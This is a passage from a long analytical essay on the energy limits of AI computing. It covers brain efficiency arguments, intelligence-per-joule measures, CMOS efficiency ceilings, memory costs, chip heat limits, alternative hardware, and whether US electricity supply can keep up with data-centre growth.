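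The physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed also differ in emphasis. David Wolpert thought that the brain uses so much energy that evolution has presumably optimised it heavily, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), he mentions cells that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Both can be right, because evolution could optimise the brain only within the limits of living cells.

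Cannell's most useful point is that the brain saves energy by computing where it stores data. A synapse both stores a number and computes with it, whereas a GPU has to fetch the number from memory. He estimates that the brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁵ bits, and that a GPU system fetching all of them 100 times a second would use 300 kilowatts on the fetching alone. If a thousand copies of the same mind ran together and shared each fetch, total power use would fall to about 1 kilowatt per copy. The brain's design therefore has its greatest advantage inside a body, because a robot with its own computer can't share fetches between copies as a large data centre can.

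Even if Cannell is right, AGI remains possible. He was arguing against the forecast that an AI would suddenly improve itself by many orders of magnitude on existing hardware, and he expects smooth but transformative progress. His argument implies that chips have limited room to become more efficient than brains, which is a problem only for plans that depend on such gains.

### Calories and the size of the brain

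Dettmers uses the brain differently, as a precedent. He argues that the calories available to an animal limit how many neurons it can have, and that a primate's diet predicts its neuron count "within 99% accuracy", though he gives no source for this. Cooking raised the limit for humans by making food easier to digest. He says we have now reached the new limit, because a pregnant woman has to feed two brains and her gut could not supply both if brains were any larger. He calls our present intelligence a physical boundary and says that digital computation is close to the same limits.

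Brains use a lot of energy. According to Scientific American, the brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight, and in newborns it takes 65% of the calories used at rest. But the energy demands of pregnancy don't obviously impose a hard limit on brain size. A newborn uses roughly 8 watts at rest, about 5 of them in the brain. A brain one-tenth larger would need another half a watt, or some 10 kilocalories a day, which is less than a sugar cube contains. Growing the extra tissue also takes energy, and biologists take seriously the idea that the mother's metabolism, more than the width of her pelvis, determines when a baby must be born. But that would limit only growth before birth. A newborn's brain is about a third of its adult size, and other people can help provide the food for the rest of its growth.

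Dettmers's own example also shows that the limit can change. If cooking raised it, then it depended on how our ancestors got their food, and most people today can buy far more calories than a forager could find. Human brains have not grown in response for evolutionary rather than physical reasons, since evolution is slow and larger brains no longer lead to more surviving children.

Brain size is also a weak guide to intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales have nearly twice as many neurons as people do in the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning. People also differ greatly in mathematical ability, though their brains use about the same power. A reader's comment below *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* argues that because evolution had to fit the brain to 20 watts and a birth canal, a designer free of both constraints would probably build something very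 different.

The main trouble with the precedent is that a brain can use only the calories one body can find and digest, whereas the owner of a computing site can buy more power. The 41-megawatt site in the earlier example of a training run draws as much power as two million brains. Computers may be close to limits of their own, but the limit on how much food a pregnant woman can digest is not evidence that they are.

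### Measuring intelligence per joule

If FLOP are a poor measure of thinking, it would help to measure intelligence per joule directly. Researchers made several attempts in 2025 and 2026. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), the most practical of these, compares combinations of models and chips. Accuracy per watt is the share of questions a system answers correctly, divided by its average power draw. Accuracy per joule divides that share by the energy used per question, so it also accounts for the time taken.

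Performance per watt and performance per joule can rank the same machines differently. Suppose two machines both answer 80% of questions correctly, one drawing 50 watts for 40 seconds per question and the other drawing 400 watts for 2 seconds. The slow machine is eight times better per watt, but the fast one is two and a half times better per joule because it uses 800 joules per question instead of 2,000. Either ratio can also favour a weak system. A model that gets 40% right on a tenth of the energy scores higher per joule than one that gets 90% right, even if it misses every question that people need answered.

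*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) defines intelligence as a weighted sum of scores on a list of tasks and divides a system's power by it. Perrier then uses Landauer's limit to derive the minimum power needed for a given amount of intelligence. He assumes that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, on the grounds that planning means merging and discarding possible futures, but says it is unclear how far this holds. Nobody has measured the constant of proportionality, so the theorem can't be used to calculate the minimum watts for a human-level machine. The measure also depends on which tasks and weights are chosen. A person and a language model would rank very differently on a list of laundry and dishes than on a list of theorems.

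Takahashi and Hayashi accept this problem and call their results "benchmark-relative rather than universal". One of their two measures counts the bits of structure that a system learns per joule. Their example compares two language models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, both trained on 300 billion tokens. The larger model predicts a test text better, so it could encode the text in 2.98 bits per token instead of 3.44, which saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

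The choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary, and with ten billion the figure would be 1 bit per joule. It therefore can't show how close a model is to Landauer's limit or to a brain, but it can be used to compare two models on the same text with the same energy accounting. Takahashi and Hayashi also use it to express the diminishing returns in a scaling law. With an exponent of one-sixth, each doubling of training compute cuts the bits gained from a further joule by a little more than half.

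Their other measure, empowerment per joule, is meant for robots and other systems that act. It is the number of distinguishable outcomes a system can reliably bring about, expressed in bits, divided by the energy spent. A robot that could put a cup in any of eight places would have 3 bits of empowerment. But the measure depends on what the robot's body makes possible, not on how well its controller chooses, so two identical robots would get the same score even if one dropped every cup.

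## How much more efficient AI chips can become

Computers have become more energy-efficient throughout their history, but more slowly since about 2000. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 (59% a year) and every 2.7 years after that (29% a year). At the newer rate, efficiency rises thirteenfold in a decade, compared with a hundredfold at the earlier rate.

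### Why the gains slowed

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without making chips hotter. Switching a transistor uses energy in proportion to CV², where C is its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension of a chip's components by 30% and lower the voltage by 30%, capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and V² to 0.49, so each switch takes about a third as much energy. The smaller transistor can also switch about 40% more often, so it uses about half as much power as before. Because it also takes up half the area, engineers could fit twice as many transistors in the same space without producing more heat.

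This method, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. If its supply voltage is lowered, the threshold voltage at which it turns on must be lowered too, and lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can multiply the leakage by ten. The supply voltage is still about 0.7 volts. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by 30% reduces the energy per switch by only 30%, and raising the speed as before would double the heat per square centimetre. Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds. The H100 runs at 1.83 gigahertz, slower than many desktop processors of 2005.

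According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, the speed of single processors grew by 52% a year in the 1980s but by only 3% a year by 2018. Designers turned to specialised chips instead. Google's first TPU, a chip for running trained neural networks, was 80 times as energy-efficient at that job as a general-purpose processor. That gain was larger than any from a single round of shrinking transistors, but designers can remove the general-purpose circuits only once.

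### Whether GPUs peaked in 2018

Chips for neural networks have improved faster than the general trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that rate for the best GPUs and TPUs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of whole AI supercomputers rose 34% a year, almost entirely because of better chips.

Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long counts as no faster.

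These figures contradict Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, offers about 37 times the adjusted performance per dollar of its P100, from 2016. A peak in 2018 would require the whole 37-fold gain to have come in the first two years, but the GB300 also offers about 3.6 times the adjusted performance per dollar of the A100, from 2020.

Dettmers argues more convincingly that manufacturers relied on features they could add only once. A rough breakdown of the nine years from the P100 to the GB300 partly supports this. The GB300 has about 200 times the P100's adjusted performance. If each chip's score is based on its shortest floating-point format, 16 bits for the P100 and 4 bits for the GB300, operations per second rose about 800-fold.

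| Source of the increase, 2016–2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 |
| Circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers | about 5 |
| More power (300 watts to 1,400) | 4.7 |
| Everything else | about 8.5 |

The factor of five for these special circuits is the least certain. A hardware study republished by ALLPCB, an electronics site, found that 16-bit arithmetic on them was roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A factor of two comes from using numbers half as long, which leaves a factor of five for the circuits.

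On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the increase came from shorter numbers, special circuits and extra power. Manufacturers can't repeat the first two many times, and extra power doesn't save energy. The remaining 8.5-fold gain came from smaller transistors, more silicon and better design. It works out at about 27% a year, close to the 29% for computers in general since 2000. So the underlying improvement continued after 2018, but much more slowly than headline speeds rose.

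Improvement in energy efficiency may have slowed further since the H100. The GB300, which came three years later, does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second but draws twice the power, so it does only 25% more operations per joule. Other Blackwell chips run at lower power and are somewhat more efficient. One generation is a small sample, but Epoch AI's 40% figure dates from October 2024, when Blackwell's power consumption was still uncertain.

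Prices could keep falling for a while even if chips stopped improving. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays a manufacturer's price for its own chips, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. Stronger competition could reduce that profit, but it would not reduce the electricity a chip needs.

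### The ceiling for CMOS, step by step

Ho and colleagues calculate the minimum energy for a single 4-bit operation on a CMOS chip at room temperature by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them.

They assume that each reliable switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, then estimate how many switches an operation needs. A published design for a 4-bit multiplier needs 368 transistors, which they reduce to 300 to allow for a better layout. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch at any one time, which gives 30 switches per operation. Their upper estimate is 3,000, because a real chip also needs circuits to direct the work.

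The H100 shows how large this overhead can be. It has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. At the geometric midpoint of both ranges, an operation takes 300 switches and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

For the wires, the energy per operation is

E = C_L × L × N × V²

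where C_L is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the length of wire per transistor, N is the number of wires charged and V is the supply voltage. The table gives present values and the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider possible at the limit.

| Quantity | Today | At the limit | Middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per metre (farads) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
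| Wire per transistor (nanometres) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Wires charged per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |

With the middle values, the wires also take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. (The range that Ho and colleagues print for the wires omits the square on the voltage, though their formula includes it. Their final estimate is too high to have come from the version without the square, so the slip does not seem to have affected it.)

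Leakage matters little. Older, flat transistors leaked about 10 nanoamperes each. If the H100's 80 billion transistors did the same, they would waste 520 watts, most of what the chip draws. In the 2010s manufacturers switched to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current much better. At the leakage Ho and colleagues cite for FinFETs made by a roughly 10-nanometre process, the same number of transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage needs more careful treatment at very low voltages.

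Adding the middle values for wires and transistors gives about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues ran a simulation that drew every quantity at random from its range, and got an average of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. This is lower because in most draws either the wires or the transistors use far more energy than their middle value, and the larger amount makes up most of the total.

Their rule is that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which puts this ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be as low as 40-fold or as high as 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the ceiling in 16 years, or in 11 to 21 years across that range. At 27% a year, the rate left over in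 the breakdown of GPU gains, a 207-fold improvement would take 22 years.

A gain of this size could make much larger training runs affordable. If chips reached the efficiency ceiling, and cooling and the other equipment improved by the same factor, a training run 10,000 times as large as today's would use about 4,800 gigawatt-hours, instead of the million it would use on H100s. The electricity would cost roughly $480 million.

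### What the ceiling takes for granted

No physical law guarantees that engineers can reach the middle values. For the wires, these values imply a threefold cut in capacitance, a fivefold cut in length and an eightfold cut in V². Together, these cuts would reduce the energy needed to charge each wire by a factor of about 130.

The chip industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues use for some of their figures, projects far less improvement. It shows no reduction in capacitance per metre over 15 years, and Ho and colleagues found no meaningful reduction since 2007 either. The roadmap projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and that the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to that spacing, the energy needed to charge one would fall by a factor of only 1.7 from today's level.

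Designers could also remove some of the H100's overhead. Removing all of it, which is unlikely, would improve efficiency by another factor of ten. Combined with the roadmap's 1.7-fold gain, that would be a 17-fold improvement, enough for about eight years of growth at 40% a year. To improve efficiency further, engineers would need advances that the roadmap did not foresee.

Voltage is the least certain input. In theory a transistor can still switch at 36 millivolts, but it then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Ho and colleagues set their lower bound at 0.1 volts. Other researchers they cite think practical chips need 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 more to drive enough current. If those researchers are right, the middle values allow a gain of roughly 80-fold instead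 of 200-fold.

Present chips are still far below the CMOS limit on efficiency. Counting 8-bit operations, the GB300 is 25% more efficient than the H100, which reduces the possible improvement from 207-fold to about 165-fold. Counting 4-bit operations directly gives a larger figure. Nvidia rates the GB300 at 1.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations per second, or 1.1 × 10¹³ per joule, about 440 times below the limit. The two results differ because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. The GB300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, whereas the rule implies a factor of four. Recent progress has been slow, as Dettmers says, but not because chips reached the CMOS limit.

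### The energy cost of moving data

Arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of the H100's power. At 0.15 picojoules each, 10¹⁵ operations per second would take 150 of its 700 watts. Even if arithmetic took no energy, the chip would be less than 30% more efficient.

Most of the remaining energy goes to moving and managing data. The next table shows Ho and colleagues' figures for energy per bit, multiplied by 16.

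| Step | Energy (picojoules) | Equivalent in 16-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Carrying 16 bits across a chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Fetching 16 bits from main memory | 80 | 530 |
| Sending 16 bits to another chip | 16 to 160 | 110 to 1,070 |

The CMOS ceiling accounts only for the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, on the assumption that they represent the whole chip. It seriously omits the energy needed to move data to and from main memory. On an H100, fetching a 16-bit number takes as much energy as the whole chip uses for about 114 operations, so a program that uses each number a few hundred times uses most of its energy for computing. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation would take 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, but fetching a 4-bit number with today's memory would still take 20 picojoules, the same energy as 94,000 operations.

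Each token takes two operations per parameter, so a server would have to work on some 47,000 answers at once before arithmetic used as much energy as fetching parameters. Training processes millions of tokens together, so it can reuse each fetched parameter more times if the chip has room for the intermediate results. The 200-fold gain is therefore realistic only if engineers also make memory much more efficient or put far more of it on the chip. This is the best support for Dettmers's emphasis on data movement.

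Memory speed has also improved more slowly than computing speed. In the study that ALLPCB republished, computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, computing performance grows 20-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth fivefold. From the H100 to the GB300, however, Nvidia kept the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth nearly the same.

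### What better memory and links can add

FLOP per joule can also understate progress, because a chip that is mostly waiting for data benefits more from faster memory than from faster arithmetic. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for this by adding memory and the links between chips to the usual count of FLOP per second (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*).

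Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the index's estimate that a GB300 can handle about 25 times as much work from AI agents as an H100, although it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Since the GB300 draws twice the power, it does about 12 times as much of this work per joule, but only 25% more 8-bit operations.

Much of the gain comes from connecting more chips. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes. A group of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be split across several groups, which exchange data over slower links. A rack of 72 GB300s, connected by fast links, has about 20,000 gigabytes. The model takes up 5% of that, and the rest can hold the context of thousands of conversations. Each time the chips fetch the parameters from memory, they can use them for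 all of these conversations. Epoch AI estimates that GB300s in groups of 72 have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The figures come from a model of how chips behave, so actual servers may do better or worse.

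This kind of progress can continue only until the arithmetic circuits are always busy. If a GB300 does 25 times as much work as an H100 with 2.5 times the arithmetic speed, and both chips use 8-bit numbers, it must use ten times as large a share of its arithmetic capacity. Since that share can't exceed 100%, the H100 can be using no more than 10% of its capacity on such work. When chips get close to full use, work per joule can grow only as fast as FLOP per joule.

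Nvidia's figures for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, suggest that AI chips have not yet reached their efficiency limit. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, a Vera Rubin rack produced up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as a GB300 rack on coding by agents. Nvidia also submitted results in November to MLPerf, an industry benchmark, and *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain over the previous generation.

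Both numbers depend heavily on how fast each user wants an answer. Nexithon Technologies gives two results for Vera Rubin from the same MLPerf round. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804, or 161 for each user. The first setting yields 61 times as much output and probably uses far less than 61 times the power. A seller can therefore make an old machine look very inefficient by comparing it with a new one at a speed the old one can reach for only a few users. A buyer who can accept slower answers would gain less from the new machine.

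Even with that discount, the figures fit poorly with Dettmers's prediction that the only remaining gains would come from improving the rack and would run out in 2026 or 2027. The Vera Rubin and GB300 racks both link 72 GPUs, so the latest improvement did not come from linking more GPUs. It could have come from other features that manufacturers can add only once, and his deadline has not passed.

Some efficiency gains don't require a new processor. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested eight Blackwell GPUs on recorded coding sessions. Without extra storage, the system spent 60% of its prompt-reading work recomputing context it had already processed. Adding shared flash storage to keep that context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold.

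### How much heat a chip can shed

Efficiency limits how much computation a chip can do per joule, and heat separately limits how much computation fits in a small space. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (2003), Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues looked for the heat limit by imagining the smallest possible electronic switch, a single electron in one of two wells with an energy barrier between them.

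Landauer's limit sets the lowest useful energy barrier in a switch. With that barrier, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle requires the switch to be at least 1.5 nanometres wide and its switching time to be at least 0.04 picoseconds. If engineers packed such switches edge to edge and ran them all at full speed, each square centimetre would give off between 5 and 10 megawatts, compared with about 6,000 watts for the surface of the Sun.

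Zhirnov and colleagues thought cooling could in practice remove several hundred watts per square centimetre from a flat chip. The best experiment they cite removed 790 watts per square centimetre by running water through tiny channels in the silicon. At 500 watts per square centimetre, engineers would have to run the ideal switches 10,000 times more slowly than their physical limit, or leave most of the space empty. They concluded that designers would eventually have to choose between packing switches densely and running them fast.

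Refrigerating the chip does not get around this. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, Landauer's limit is about a quarter of its room-temperature value. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 2.9 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, so the total energy is the same as at room temperature. In practice the total is higher, because electrons can tunnel through a thin barrier however cold it is.

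The H100 gives off about 86 watts of heat per square centimetre, which leaves some room for an increase. The GB300 draws twice the power but spreads it over two large pieces of silicon, so its heat per square centimetre is about the same. Designers have so far handled higher power by adding silicon area.

Stacking chips would shorten the wires between memory and arithmetic, but the heat from every layer would have to leave through the same footprint. Ten layers like an H100 would give off 860 watts per square centimetre, more than the best of those experiments removed. Manufacturers already stack memory because it gives off much less heat than processors. To stack processors as well, they would have to run each layer more slowly or cool the stack from inside. Slower circuits can also work at a lower voltage, so a tall, slow stack could be quite efficient. But it would need more silicon for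 the same computation, and silicon is already the larger part of the cost.

In a comment on *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about planetary-scale waste heat, Matt Klusas draws a bleaker conclusion from Zhirnov's calculation: "Efficiency does not rescue you." This is true only for a chip packed as densely as physics allows. At any fixed density, a chip that uses half the energy per operation can do twice as many operations before it overheats. Data centres can also spread their chips out, though this creates the longer distances that worry Dettmers.

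The calculation also only partly supports tim_dettmers's comment that silicon would overheat before it matched the brain's density of computation. Carlsmith's central estimate is that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. One H100 does about as much, and its silicon would fit on a postage stamp. Heat prevents silicon from matching the brain only if the brain does far more computation than Carlsmith's estimate.

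### Alternatives to ordinary chips

The CMOS ceiling does not apply to chips that recover their energy, compute with analogue signals or do arithmetic inside the memory. Researchers have built all three kinds, so we can judge them by how they have performed.

Reversible logic has the most room for efficiency gains in theory. In *Bennett clocking of quantum dot cellular automata*, Lent, Liu and Lu (2006) answered Zhirnov's argument with a design in which the positions of electrons in tiny cells represent bits. The circuit keeps its intermediate results until it has produced the answer, then undoes the steps in reverse order, so it never has to erase a bit that it has no copy of. They calculated that this would use extremely little energy without making circuits more complex, though a circuit that runs backwards after each answer takes longer to accept new work. In *Comment and Reply 2007*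 (2007), Zhirnov's side replied that switches based on charge, spin or light obey the same physics and share similar limits.

Experiments have gone furthest with superconductors. In 2021 researchers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 superconducting switches that recover most of their energy. They estimated that the technology uses about 80 times less energy than ordinary transistors, even including the energy needed to cool it to about 4 kelvin. The result supports the principle, but it is weak evidence about a complete AI system because the H100 has four million times as many transistors as their processor had switches.

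Analogue chips store each parameter as an electrical conductance. Applying voltages to a grid of these conductances produces currents that add up to the result of a matrix multiplication, so the chip doesn't have to move the parameters between memory and a processor. In 2023 IBM researchers reported up to 12.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on a chip of this kind, about four times the H100's 8-bit peak. Five of the chips together ran a speech-recognition network of 45 million parameters, with some of the computation done on other hardware. A trillion-parameter model is about 22,000 times as large, and analogue errors make large networks harder to run accurately.

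Digital chips can save much of the same energy by keeping memory beside the arithmetic circuits. IBM's NorthPole, also from 2023, classified 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a comparable process. But it holds only 224 megabytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit parameters would need at least 2,200 of these chips, and passing data between them would use up some of the energy saved.

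Brain-like chips imitate neurons that send signals only when there is information to pass on, so idle parts use little energy. Intel's Hala Point, a system of 1,152 such chips, draws up to 2,600 watts. Intel claimed that the system performed more than 15 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule when running conventional networks, about five times the H100's peak efficiency. Intel built Hala Point for research, and it has not been used to train or serve a frontier language model.

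Any of these advantages would be valuable if it carried over to large models. A fivefold gain equals almost five years of progress at 40% a year. But a peak figure from a small test is hard to compare with the efficiency of a GPU running a complete model, and GPUs improve while competing chips are in development.

The designs that Peake lists as actually deployed are less exotic. Besides GPUs, they are Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which pass numbers directly from one arithmetic unit to the next; Cerebras's processor, which fills an entire silicon wafer; and Groq's inference chip. All of them use ordinary digital transistors, so the CMOS ceiling applies to their arithmetic. They save energy mainly by moving data to and from distant memory less often. That saving also depends on keeping the chips busy, since Cerebras's system draws more power when idle than Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs do.

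## Whether electricity and cooling can keep up

Companies are adding computing capacity faster than chips are becoming more efficient, so AI needs more power every year. One division gives the rate:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ growth in efficiency

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the power needed for new chips doubles about every 14 months; if it improves by 27%, the power needed nearly doubles every year.

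Records for the largest AI data centre give a rough check on the 1.4 figure. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. These rates are 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.4-fold annual growth in computing capacity per unit of power. The check is not fully independent, because Epoch AI sometimes works out a site's power from the number of chips in it.

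A longer training run also needs less power, because it spreads the same energy over more days. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, finds that frontier training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, while the power for a run has grown only 2.2-fold. The difference came from better efficiency and from runs lengthening by 25–50% a year. Runs now last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer while methods improve. EPRI therefore assumes that runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year. If compute kept growing at the same pace, power per run would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, given EPRI's range for efficiency.

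### How much power AI uses now

All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. The largest site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it at about 1,037 MW of IT power, which covers chips, servers and network equipment but not cooling. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which held the record from June at 946 MW, came second. The largest AI machine of January 2019 had a capacity of 13 MW.

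The record may be about to grow more slowly. The biggest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 GW in the spring of 2028, about half of what the trend predicts for that date. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because it fitted the trend to only six records and could have missed some projects. But a missed project would have to reach 4.6 GW by then to match the trend, and it would need to be well under way already, since the sites that Epoch AI tracks took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW.

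The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) reports that data centres' electricity consumption rose by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for all electricity consumption, and that consumption at AI-focused sites rose even faster. The agency expects data centres' consumption to double by 2030 and that of AI-focused sites to triple. Tripling the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used in 2025 gives 465 TWh a year, an average power draw of 53 GW.

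The IEA's projected tripling in five years is growth of only 25% a year. If AI's consumption kept to its trend of growing 1.8-fold a year, it would multiply by 18 over the same period and pass the IEA's 2030 figure during 2027. That trend can't continue to 2030, at least without a boom in power station construction. In 2030 alone, AI would need about 140 GW more on average, but world generation growing at 3% a year would add only about 120 GW for all uses. Consumption in 2030 will probably fall between the IEA's projection and the trend, at a level that depends on how fast suppliers can deliver power to particular sites.

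### Whether electricity is the main constraint

Most of those sites are in the United States, where researchers disagree about how serious the shortage is. In early 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

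The argument depends on the difference between what a power station can produce and what grid operators can count on when demand peaks. The rated capacity of American power stations has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW. But wind and solar replaced much of the coal capacity, and they may produce little when people need electricity most. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, counts 95% of a nuclear plant's rated capacity as dependable, compared with 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By this measure, 1 GW of dependable supply takes 1.3 GW of gas plants or 7.7 GW of solar panels without batteries.

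When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had not grown since 2010 and might have shrunk. It concluded that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. New data centres in Northern Virginia already waited up to seven years for power. Nuclear plants will not help much before the 2030s, because only a few closed reactors can restart and CSIS expects new designs to contribute significantly only by the mid-2030s.

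In December 2025 Epoch AI argued the opposite in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, saying that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky gives similar reasons. American generation was flat for decades because demand was flat, so its past growth is a poor guide to how fast it could grow. AI companies can also afford expensive ways of getting power quickly, since electricity is a small part of their costs. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky thinks that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by 2030 and that supply will probably keep up.

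These positions are closer than they sound. CSIS ranks electricity against chips and other inputs, and even the scarcest input may cause only a modest delay. CSIS also says that developers care far more about getting power soon than about its price, citing xAI's costly rented generators. The disagreement is about how much power such workarounds can supply.

Events since early 2025 fit Epoch AI's view better. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, in January 2026 and that Colossus 2 would do so in February. It later estimated that they had passed 1 GW by March and June respectively. These delays are within the margin of error for its dates, so they are not evidence of a serious hold-up. But nobody can observe what companies would have built with unlimited power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said his company would build bigger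 training clusters if it could get the energy.

### Generation and connection

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them. Before a grid operator connects a new power station or data centre, it simulates how electricity would flow at peak demand. If a power line would overload, the operator designs an upgrade and estimates the cost, and the developer decides whether to pay.

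Grid operators mostly handle connection requests in order of arrival and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue. Developers therefore apply before they have customers, and sometimes in several places for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can change which upgrades the remaining projects need, so the operator may have to repeat its studies. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to signing was 34 months. By October 2025, requests to connect data centres in Texas totalled 143.5 GW, although demand on the state's main grid had never exceeded 85.9 GW.

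CSIS and Works in Progress can both be right, because a grid can run short of power for a few hours while having plenty of energy over the year. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough capacity to meet its projected peak, and faster paperwork alone would not end that shortage of generation. But on the Texas grid, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data centre that could do without grid power when supply is tightest would need far less new construction.

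China's experience is evidence that the American shortage comes from past decisions about what to build. Fortune (2025) reports that China's reserve margin, the capacity it has beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80–100%. If that figure counts wind and solar at their rated capacity, the dependable margin is smaller. Data centres are also projected to account for 6% of the growth in China's electricity demand from 2024 to 2030, compared with 38% of the growth in America's, according to figures cited in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

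China has plentiful electricity but not the largest AI sites. At the end of 2025, the largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's data had 221 MW of IT power, about a third of New Carlisle's capacity at the time. Epoch AI covers the United States more thoroughly, so it may have missed some Chinese sites. Still, the gap suggests that shortages of chips and money can hold a country back even when it has enough electricity.

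### Using the grid when others don't

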